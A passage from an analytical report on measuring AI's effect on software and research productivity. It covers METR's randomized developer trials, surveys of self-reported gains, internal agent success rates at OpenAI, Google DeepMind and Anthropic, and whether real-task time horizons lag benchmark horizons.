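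Besides overoptimism, the evidence supported four explanations for the slowdown. The developers knew the code well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer said the model lacked the context that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older versions, and that this was very hard to explain to it.

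Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. The recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. But they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's work and 4% waiting for it, in addition to time spent writing prompts.

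A simple calculation shows how familiarity and unreliability can combine. Suppose a task takes *h* minutes by hand, asking the AI and checking its answer takes *c* minutes, and the answer is usable with probability *p*. If it isn't usable, the developer does the task by hand after all. The expected time with AI is

c + (1 − p) × h

which is shorter than *h* only if *p* is greater than c/h. If *c* is 15 minutes, a newcomer who needs 100 minutes for the task saves time as long as the AI succeeds more than 15% of the time. An expert who needs only 20 minutes saves time only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time.

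Becker suggests that AI might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers could accept its work without much checking, though the trial did not measure this threshold. He also points out that the parts of a job often depend on each other. If AI does the first part quickly but can't do the second, the developer may have to work out what the AI did before continuing, so doing both parts by hand can be faster.

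The explanations with evidence against them mostly attribute the slowdown to how the experiment was run. For example, some developers switched editors to use Cursor, but those who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI. METR found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. Other ways of analysing the data gave similar slowdowns.

A popular objection is that the developers didn't know how to use the tools, since only 44% had tried Cursor before. METR left this question unresolved. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as the rest, and the slowdown didn't shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The only developer initially known to have more than 50 hours of experience was roughly 25% faster with AI, which seemed to support the objection. But a second developer later told METR they had over 100 hours of experience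 before the trial, and including their tasks brings the average effect for developers with more than 50 hours to about zero.

Developers may also have accepted working more slowly because AI made the work easier. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, and one said that working with AI "felt like less effort". If easier work also feels faster, this could explain part of the gap between the measured times and what developers believed.

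The slowdown conflicts with METR's time-horizon chart less than it might seem to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, measured against people who were new to each task. The trial's tasks took about two hours on average for people who knew the code intimately. In METR's small comparison on its own code, outsiders needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, an outsider would need 10 to 36 hours for a typical task in the trial, far longer than the tasks the model could usually do alone.

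### How similar are AI researchers?

Engineers at AI companies also work on large codebases they know well, and much of that knowledge is probably not written down. The trial is therefore more relevant to the pace of AI research than experiments in which people write small programs from scratch.

But AI research also includes much work that the trial left out. A researcher with a new idea may write a short script, run it once and never maintain it, so the strict standards of a project like scikit-learn matter much less. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains from AI on small new projects and in unfamiliar code. One participant who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points in saving or sharing code, thought AI had saved three hours on a task involving them. Developers also said that the trial's tasks were shorter than their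 usual ones, and none consisted of reviewing other people's code or discussing designs.

Staff at AI companies probably have more practice with AI agents than the trial's participants did, and they may also have unreleased models and a much larger budget for running them. Cursor normally generated only a few thousand tokens (word fragments) of output, while an AI company can have a model attempt the same problem many times and pick the best answer. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor estimate of how AI affected research staff at these companies, even in early 2025, although their own impressions may have been as unreliable as the participants'.

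### The second trial

METR started a new trial with newer AI tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part, and the data cover more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were too unreliable to show how much AI was helping.

The table compares the two trials. The last column converts each change in time into uplift, where a value below 1 means AI slowed the developers down.

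| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

METR describes the second result as a "speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. The estimate for the original group went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, although *Vibe Coding* reports that it was essentially unchanged. If the two estimates are treated as independent, they differ by a little over two standard errors, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the change. But both of the new confidence intervals include zero.

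The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A growing share refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR (2026) had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people refuse, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

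Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take equally long by hand. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, for an average saving of 26%. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of only 10%, even if the other six are assigned at random.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the real gain. Some developers also did not finish some of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the measured average time without AI would be too short, and the estimates would understate the gain further.

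The bound isn't certain, though. Some developers said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, and if it was worse with AI, part of the measured time saving came from doing less. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how much time the first task had taken. METR's argument also addresses bias but not chance, so the real gain for the ten returning developers could be smaller than 18% because the sample is so small.

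The estimate for the new developers doesn't fit METR's earlier explanations very well. Their projects were more varied and included smaller and newer ones, where AI should have helped more than in the large, mature projects of the first trial. Yet their estimated saving was only 4%. The intervals overlap too much to draw conclusions from the difference, and the new developers may have withheld more of the tasks best suited to AI. Kokotajlo uses their uplift of 1.04 as a floor, which seems reasonable, but METR believes this group was missing many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI.

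### What technical workers report

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals because respondents don't have to give up AI. For *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR surveyed 349 people between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked in three ways how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answers for early 2026 ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One question also covered other years, and its medians were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026, and an expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

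METR asked separately about speed, and the median answer was 3 times. Speed can exaggerate the benefit because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In METR's example, someone spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI makes no difference to the rest of the week, the overall speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times. But if the website hardly matters, the value of the week's work has barely changed.

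METR doubts the answers about value too. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Two of the questions should have produced roughly the same number but did not.

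The trial gives a rough idea of how large the error in self-reports could be. Its developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, their figure of 2 times for March 2026 would really be about 1.3. This is only an illustration, since the trial measured speed, the survey asked about value, and the people were different. The bias could also have grown or shrunk as the tools improved.

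The survey's trend doesn't clearly support the uplift forecasts either. Kokotajlo assumes that the gain above 1 doubles every five months. In the survey, it rose from 0.3 to 1 in a year, a doubling time of about seven months. Respondents forecast a gain of 1.5 for the following year, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. They may be poor forecasters, but anyone who cites their answers for the past year as evidence of rapid growth should also explain why they expect much slower growth in the next.

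### Has anything replaced the 2025 result?

To fix the experiment, METR proposed running shorter, better-paid trials so that fewer developers refuse to take part, or giving everyone the same task so that nobody can withhold tasks best suited to AI. It could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would reduce the withholding of tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part, and the estimates would be less precise. Trials will also get more expensive if AI keeps improving, because METR has to pay for the extra hours developers spend working without it.

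METR's November 2026 pilot gave everyone the same task, but it compared two AI models and had no group working without AI. Calculating uplift from its result would require measuring how much the older model, Claude Opus 4.6, helps on that task.

Other recent studies cover many more people but don't randomize access to AI. The Harvard study of code review delays, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), compared companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose more than output did. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes another study in which developers with AI wrote much more code without a matching increase in new software releases. Both studies suggest that gains in finished products are now smaller than gains in coding speed, a difference that a trial of individual tasks would mostly miss. Neither measures how much longer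 an expert would need for a given task without AI.

The 19% slowdown is therefore a result about the tools of early 2025. METR believes that developers were probably getting more out of AI by early 2026, and the second trial suggests the same, but no equally clean measurement has replaced the first. Current estimates of uplift include a probable lower bound of about 1.2, from ten developers, and survey medians between 1.4 and 2. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff go as high as 12, which METR considers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The first trial is a good reason to discount the self-reports, but we can't use it to work out by how much.

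## How often do AI agents finish real research tasks inside AI companies?

AI companies can study how well their agents work without running a trial, because their researchers already give agents real tasks and the companies keep records. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published figures from inside their research departments in 2026. The figures don't measure uplift, since nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without AI. But the tasks come from AI research, so they are closer than any benchmark to the work that forecasts of an automated coder are about.

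OpenAI has published the most detail. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported success rates from January to July. A November update with the same main title extended the figures to October and added results for different types of work.

### What OpenAI counts as success

OpenAI looked at sessions in which members of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects as well as researchers, used coding agents for their normal work. An "agentic classifier", an AI system that can take several steps to reach a verdict, judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI then sorted the tasks by how long a person would have taken. These times are estimates, whereas METR timed people doing most of its shorter tasks.

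OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Suppose agents succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, fail at 40, and the outcome of the other 20 is unclear. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the real one could be from 40% to 60%.

In the September report, a task could count as a success even if a person had helped. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. In the November report, only tasks that agents completed on their own counted as successes. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI also updated its methodology between the two reports. Joining the two sets of figures into one trend would therefore be a mistake. Even for the tasks counted in November, a researcher had to choose the task and describe it to the agent.

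OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as an AI system that people can direct to do clearly specified research jobs, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition includes no minimum success rate. A month later, agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

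### The results from March to October

The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own, according to the November report.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A researcher who gave an agent ten three-hour tasks in October could expect it to finish four or five, up from two or three in March. She would still have to check which ones it had finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

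METR's formula can turn these rates into rough time horizons. The estimates below come from placing each group of tasks at the geometric mean of its range's endpoints (2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes) and drawing a logistic curve through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

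The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, but the 80% horizon hardly moved. This is because agents became proportionally much more likely to finish long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones, which made the October curve flatter.

The 80% horizons are very uncertain because they are extrapolated from much longer tasks. If the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes. Even so, a forecaster could find either fast growth or very little in the same data, depending on the success rate they chose.

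### Which work do agents finish?

Success rates varied at least as much by type of work as by task length. TechRadar gives OpenAI's rates for three broad categories from August to October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the report, gives the rates for answering technical questions and for building environments.

| Type of work | Completed by agents on their own |
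|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Agents did worst at building environments and at inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model and delivers its answers, although benchmarks mostly test writing code. Task length may explain part of the difference between task types, because the rates combine short and long tasks.

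Some evidence for the high rate on technical questions doesn't depend on an AI classifier. OpenAI says in its September report that researchers were posting less in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and that it knows of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. Fewer people came to the office hours that several teams held to help with experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

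An agent that does well on some steps may still fail to finish a project. If a project required building an environment, launching a training run, monitoring it and analysing the results, and the steps were independent, an agent would complete all four on its own about 5% of the time (0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58). The real figure is probably higher, because an agent that manages the first step is more likely to be working on an easy project. A person would still have to intervene in most projects of this kind.

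### Who had the ideas?

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea, though AI models helped implement them.

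OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, on the same day as the report. Researchers who worked on its pretraining described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. But researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, which refines the model after pretraining, credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

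These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to divide credit for an idea that came out of a conversation. Researchers may also prefer to think that the best ideas were theirs. But the September report is consistent with their accounts, since very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers still thought they were better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, though one pretraining researcher was not at all confident that this would last.

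#### What researchers would give up

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, being willing to give up 40% of its people for the agents implies that they multiply output per person by at least 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. That estimate is within the range of METR's survey medians, but it is no more objective than they are, because nobody had to make the trade.

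The question resembles the test for an automated coder, which is whether a company would rather give up all its software engineers than give up AI. The median respondent's answer fell well short of that threshold. The comparison is loose because a research team includes people whose main job isn't coding, and they may be harder to replace.

In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's latest internal model to the combined help of a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. This strongly supports the new model's value as an assistant, but it doesn't show that the model could do the engineer's job alone.

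### Google DeepMind's chart

Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success by task length with its Gemini 4 Argon model. According to Naam, agents there succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether agents were improving.

Naam's figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes. This happens to match the rough estimate above, but Naam first raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The difference between the two companies is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's agents are better. Researchers at the two companies may also give their agents different work, and an error of a few minutes in estimating human time is large for tasks this short. Both figures are far below the horizons that METR measures on its own tasks.

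### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic estimates how much of its research AI performs, which differs from how often agents succeed. It introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that goes from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

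If a researcher wants to fix a fault in a training run, at AL3, where AI "collaborates", Claude can do large parts of the job while she directs it closely. At AL4, where AI "leads", she gives Claude a high-level instruction and supervises while it does most of the job. At AL5, Claude would notice the fault itself, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy the repair with nobody else involved.

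Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, including roughly two thirds at AL3. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

An index like this can rise quickly even if AI improves gradually. If much of the work in February was just short of AL4, a modest improvement could have raised a large part of it to that level. The index could also rise more slowly once the remaining work is well below AL4, even if the models keep improving at the same rate.

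Anthropic's 26% also can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI reports a share of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, while Anthropic reports a share of its research work, including work that people do themselves. If OpenAI's researchers gave agents only a fifth of their work and the agents finished half of those tasks alone, agents would have completed about a tenth of the total.

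#### Claude as the rater

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method.

Claude may give AI too much credit. The records could also leave out some human help, such as a correction a researcher never mentioned. Either error would make the 26% too high. They would exaggerate the rise since February only if they had grown since then, for example because people wrote less about their supervision as it became routine.

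A more basic objection to measuring AI's share of work, from a commenter on Redwood Research's blog, is that having AI changes what work a company takes on. Suppose people lead all 100 units of a company's work, and the company then adds 35 units that it would never have done without AI. If AI leads all the new work, its share is 26%, although it hasn't taken over any of the old work. Anthropic's index could rise in this way unless it holds the mix of work constant.

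### Do the errors exaggerate the trend?

The same problem affects OpenAI's success rates. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Those changes were probably large, because the time agents spent working for each researcher grew elevenfold between May and October.

The success rates understate progress if researchers gave better agents harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if researchers learned what agents were good at and gave them more of that work. The September report has evidence for both. It found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, but also that they were using agents notably more for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two types of work agents did best on in the November figures.

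A change in the mix of tasks can raise the overall success rate substantially even if the agents don't improve. For example, if agents consistently complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve serving code, and there are no other tasks, increasing monitoring from a tenth of the tasks to half raises the overall rate from 30% to 52%. OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by giving each new model the same set of past tasks, or by reporting the success rate for each type of work every month.

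How often researchers interrupt an agent can also affect whether a success counts as the agent's own. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at their busiest. They probably interrupt each agent less often than they would if they were watching only one. Some tasks that agents would always have finished alone if left uninterrupted would then start to count as autonomous successes, which makes the agents' improvement look larger.

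Ambiguous and impossible tasks make agents look worse than they are. If 10% of tasks were impossible in both months, the success rate on the remaining two-to-four-hour tasks would have risen from about 26% to 51%. This is still a doubling, so the trend hardly changes. The correction has a much larger effect on the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, raising October's from 16 minutes to 26. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, agents could not reach 80% success at any task length. The trend would overstate agents' improvement if researchers had learned to write clearer requests, and understate it if they had started to delegate vaguer ones.

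Errors in the estimated task lengths matter less for the trend if they stay the same over time, since a constant factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. Random errors put some easy, short tasks among the long ones, which raises the apparent success rate on long tasks and flattens the curve. Errors that changed over time would be more serious. If the classifier judged a task's length partly by how much the agent did, the same job could look longer when a newer agent did more. More easy jobs would then count as long ones, and progress would look faster than it was.

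The classifier may also miss faults in work that looks finished, which would make the success rates too high. This could exaggerate the trend if newer agents make mistakes that are harder to notice.

All three companies are reporting on themselves, and each has a commercial interest in appearing to have capable agents. OpenAI had also set itself a public deadline for the research intern. These incentives probably bias the companies towards publishing measures that are rising, although OpenAI deserves some credit for including rates as low as 25%.

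Outside checks have so far helped only partly. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, and METR has spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

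## Will the gap between benchmark scores and real work close?

OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October 2026. Months earlier, METR had estimated that the best model could do tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. How this gap affects a forecast depends on whether the gap changes. If AI performance on real work trails benchmark performance by a constant delay, a forecaster can add that delay to the forecast date. If performance on real work improves more slowly, the delay grows, and if AI systems never learn some parts of the work, there may be no date to forecast.

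### The lag as a formula

Suppose the time horizon on benchmark tasks doubles every *d* months, and the horizon on real tasks is *k* times shorter. The lag, *L*, is the time since the benchmark horizon was as short as the real one is now. Over those *L* months the benchmark horizon grew by a factor of 2^(L/d), which must equal *k*. Therefore

L = d × log₂ k

If the horizon is 8 hours on the benchmark and 15 minutes on real tasks, the ratio *k* is 32, or five doublings. With a doubling time *d* of four months, real tasks lag the benchmark by 20 months. Under exponential growth, the lag stays at 20 months as long as *d* and *k* stay the same. "Thirty-two times worse" and "20 months behind" therefore describe the same gap, although the first sounds far more damaging to a forecast.

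Now suppose the horizon on real tasks doubles every *r* months, and *r* is longer than *d*. The ratio then grows, and after *m* months the lag is

L = L₀ + m × (1 − d/r)

where L₀ is the lag today. If benchmarks double every four months and real tasks every eight, the lag grows by half a month every month.

The third possibility is that AI systems can't do a share *u* of real tasks, however short these are. METR's curve then needs a ceiling:

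P(success) = (1 − u) × σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Success never rises above 1 − *u*, so if *u* is more than 20%, there is no 80% horizon. Improving the models won't change that unless it also reduces *u*.

The table shows the delay in reaching an 80% horizon of one month of work (167 hours) under each assumption, starting from 8 hours on the benchmark and 15 minutes on real tasks.

| Assumption | Lag | Time until the horizon is one month |
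|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks, doubling every 4 months | none | 1.5 years |
| Real tasks, also doubling every 4 months | stays at 20 months | 3.1 years |
| Real tasks, doubling every 8 months | grows by half a month every month | 6.3 years |
| AI can't do more than a fifth of real tasks | never closes | never |

A forecaster who measured a 20-month lag today and added 20 months to the date would be right in the second case and about three years too early in the third.

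If growth is faster than exponential, as AI Futures Project considers likely, a constant ratio between benchmark and real-task horizons no longer means a constant lag. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If the ratio stayed at 32, AI would reach a one-month horizon on real tasks about 10 months after reaching it on the benchmark, instead of 20, and the lag would keep shrinking after that.

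### Naam's comparison

The technology writer Ramez Naam made the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of horizon in November 2026. He calculates that, at 80% success, the benchmark-based estimate for OpenAI is 33 times his adjusted figure of 16 minutes, or about nine hours, and the estimate for Google is 41 times his adjusted figure of nine minutes, or about six hours. He also thinks the gap is widening, and concludes that charts of this kind are badly misleading about both current abilities and future growth.

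The benchmark side of the comparison is partly extrapolated. Naam uses a rule of thumb, based on the models METR has tested, that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is only 15 times as long as OpenAI's 16 minutes.

Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports. By the same rule of five points per doubling, the benchmark horizon should double every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate or every 3.7 months at OpenAI's.

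With a four-month doubling time, Naam's ratio of 33 for OpenAI corresponds to a lag of about 20 months (log₂ 33 is 5.04 doublings), and his ratio for Google corresponds to about 21. METR's record allows a rough check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on METR's tasks when Anthropic released it in February 2025. OpenAI's agents were at about the same level on real tasks in October 2026, 20 months later.

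The lag is less certain than this agreement suggests. A ratio of 33 implies a lag of 15 months at the 89-day doubling time that METR measured for models since 2024, and 32 months at its long-run doubling time of 196 days. The ratio is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the chart to allow for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That would put Naam's ratio anywhere from 14 to 76, and the lag from 15 to 25 months.

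Some of the ratio may arise because METR and OpenAI measure different people's time. METR times people who are new to a task, and in its small comparison they took 5 to 18 times longer than insiders. If OpenAI's classifier estimated how long an OpenAI researcher would take, this difference could account for most of the ratio, leaving a factor of 2 to 7, or roughly 3 to 11 months of lag. But OpenAI describes these times only as how long "a human" would take, and if the classifier estimated an outsider's time, the difference would explain none of the ratio.

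Naam acknowledges that METR expected a gap of up to tenfold and that the *AI 2027* forecasters also expected one, but he argues that the real gap is much larger. It isn't much larger than the allowance made by at least one of those forecasters, Lifland, who raised his required horizon from six months of real work to ten years on METR's scale, a factor of 20. Using Naam's factor of 33 instead would add 0.7 doublings, or about three months, to Lifland's forecast. Adding the full 20 months would count the same gap twice.

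The gap is a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's newer requirement of one work year. Dividing that by 33 gives 61 hours, or about a week and a half of real work. He would have to either believe that an AI system with this horizon could replace a company's programmers or raise his requirement.

Naam also compares real tasks with the original *AI 2027* scenario and finds its horizons more than 100 times too long. He concedes that even this gap is only seven doublings under exponential growth, so his argument depends mostly on the growth rate. He writes that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew dramatically more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. But the forecasts predict only about one doubling in four months, and the 80% horizon is a very poor measure of whether that happened.

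### Fast or slow growth, depending on the success rate

Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives a rough time horizon at any success rate, although OpenAI did not publish these horizons.

The midpoints of the two groups, 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, are exactly one doubling apart, so *β* is the difference between the groups' log-odds (ln(p / (1 − p)) for a success rate *p*). October's rates of 46% and 35% have log-odds of −0.16 and −0.62, so *β* is 0.46. Success reaches 50% where the log-odds are zero, which is 0.16/0.46, or 0.35 doublings, below 2 hours 50 minutes, so the 50% horizon is 2 hours 13 minutes. An 80% success rate requires log-odds of 1.39, which tasks reach when they are another 3.0 doublings shorter, so the 80% horizon is 16 minutes. The same steps for March (23% and 13%) give a *β* of 0.69.

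| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 hours | 8 hours | 3.5 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 90% | 5.6 minutes | 4.8 minutes | none: the horizon shrank |

At 30% success, progress on real tasks kept up with progress on the benchmarks. At 50% it fell slightly behind, and at 80% there was hardly any. Extending the trends to a one-month horizon gives May 2029 at 50% success and 2041 at 80%. The same four numbers could support either a constant lag or a growing one.

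The 30% row has the most support because it is closest to the rates OpenAI measured. The 90% row is almost certainly wrong, because it implies that agents got worse at tasks of a few minutes while getting much better at tasks of several hours. Either the logistic curve doesn't fit such short tasks or the mix of tasks changed, and either problem would affect the 80% row too. Measured success rates for tasks under an hour would be far better evidence than this extrapolation.

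The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's tasks is a more specific reason for doubt, because Naam's horizons for both companies fall within it. On the fitted curves, success on 30-minute tasks was 63% in March and 73% in October. If OpenAI's tasks have the same flat stretch, success on two-minute tasks would also have been about 73% in October, and the 80% horizon would be below two minutes. Raising success from 73% to just over 80% would then move the horizon past half an hour. The horizon can therefore jump after a small improvement or fail to reflect a useful one.

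Excluding impossible tasks also changes the 80% trend. If 10% of tasks were impossible in both months, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks rose from 15 to 26 minutes. The doubling time would then be 9 months instead of 19, and the projected date for a one-month horizon would be 2033 instead of 2041.

This correction is right only if the tasks were impossible for everyone. If people could do that 10% and AI systems could not, the success rates would look the same, but the gap would be persistent. To find out, someone would have to give people a sample of the tasks that the AI systems failed.

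#### Which success rate matters?

For a researcher working with an agent, the 50% horizon may be more useful than the 80% horizon. Suppose it takes her 15 minutes to brief an agent and check its work, and she does the task herself if the agent fails. If the task would take her 2 hours 13 minutes and the agent has a 50% chance of success, she spends 82 minutes on average and saves 51. If the task would take her 16 minutes and the agent has an 80% chance, she spends 18 minutes on average, 2 more than if she had done it herself.

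An automated coder has to work without a researcher, so its failures do little harm only if it notices them itself. That gives forecasters good reason to judge this milestone by the 80% horizon, even though that horizon is much harder to measure. OpenAI's data are therefore stronger evidence about how much agents help researchers than about when agents could replace them.

### The case for a lag

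The most direct evidence for a constant lag comes from Kwa and colleagues at METR, who found that models improved at similar rates on messy and clean tasks. They rated each task's messiness on 16 features, such as whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited, and whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones that take people equally long, but the researchers found no sign that progress on the messier half was leveling off.

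In the formulas, messiness increased *k* without making *r* longer than *d*. If all the differences between benchmarks and real work had this effect, a forecaster could treat them as a delay.

However, a program scored even the messiest tasks. Kwa and colleagues report little evidence of slower trends on somewhat more realistic tasks, but they don't rule out much slower trends on the work that AI would need to do to automate software engineering jobs. In the study, moderate messiness caused a delay, and a forecaster has to assume that the much messier work of a research team also causes one.

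Some failures that looked like basic weaknesses have also become rare. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1. GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its failures, compared with 2 for o1. Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. The comparison somewhat disadvantages o1, because it succeeded at more tasks and so its failures were on harder ones. Agents of both generations seemed to struggle when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information.

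Better tools might close part of the gap without better models. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that much of the recent advance probably came from code interpreters, verification and the software around models. He intends this as a criticism of the idea that larger models are enough, but it also means that companies have another way to improve their agents. Fixing the tool faults that Naam adjusts for would be an obvious start. But better tools also raise benchmark scores, so they narrow the gap only if they help more with real work, for example by giving an agent access to a team's past discussions.

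Researchers may also need time to learn how to use agents. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August they worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. In October the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day at list prices, while a 90th-percentile researcher's agents used $23,000. Most researchers had been delegating this much for only a few months, and OpenAI's figures come from that period.

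Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for the gap than it may seem. It can explain why researchers don't use a capable agent, but Naam's comparison is about tasks they had already given to agents. More experience would improve those results only if researchers wrote better instructions or chose more suitable tasks. Choosing more suitable tasks would raise the success rate without increasing how much of the work agents can do.

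### The case for a lasting gap

Benchmark designers mostly choose tasks that a program can grade, which Naam calls a selection bias towards cut-and-dried work. Lee points out that in real work, sometimes nobody knows at first which task needs doing, the goal can change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

Selection explains why scores are too high, but the gap will grow only if AI systems improve more slowly on the work that benchmarks leave out. This may happen because companies can train models more easily on tasks that can be checked automatically. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to train models on, because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

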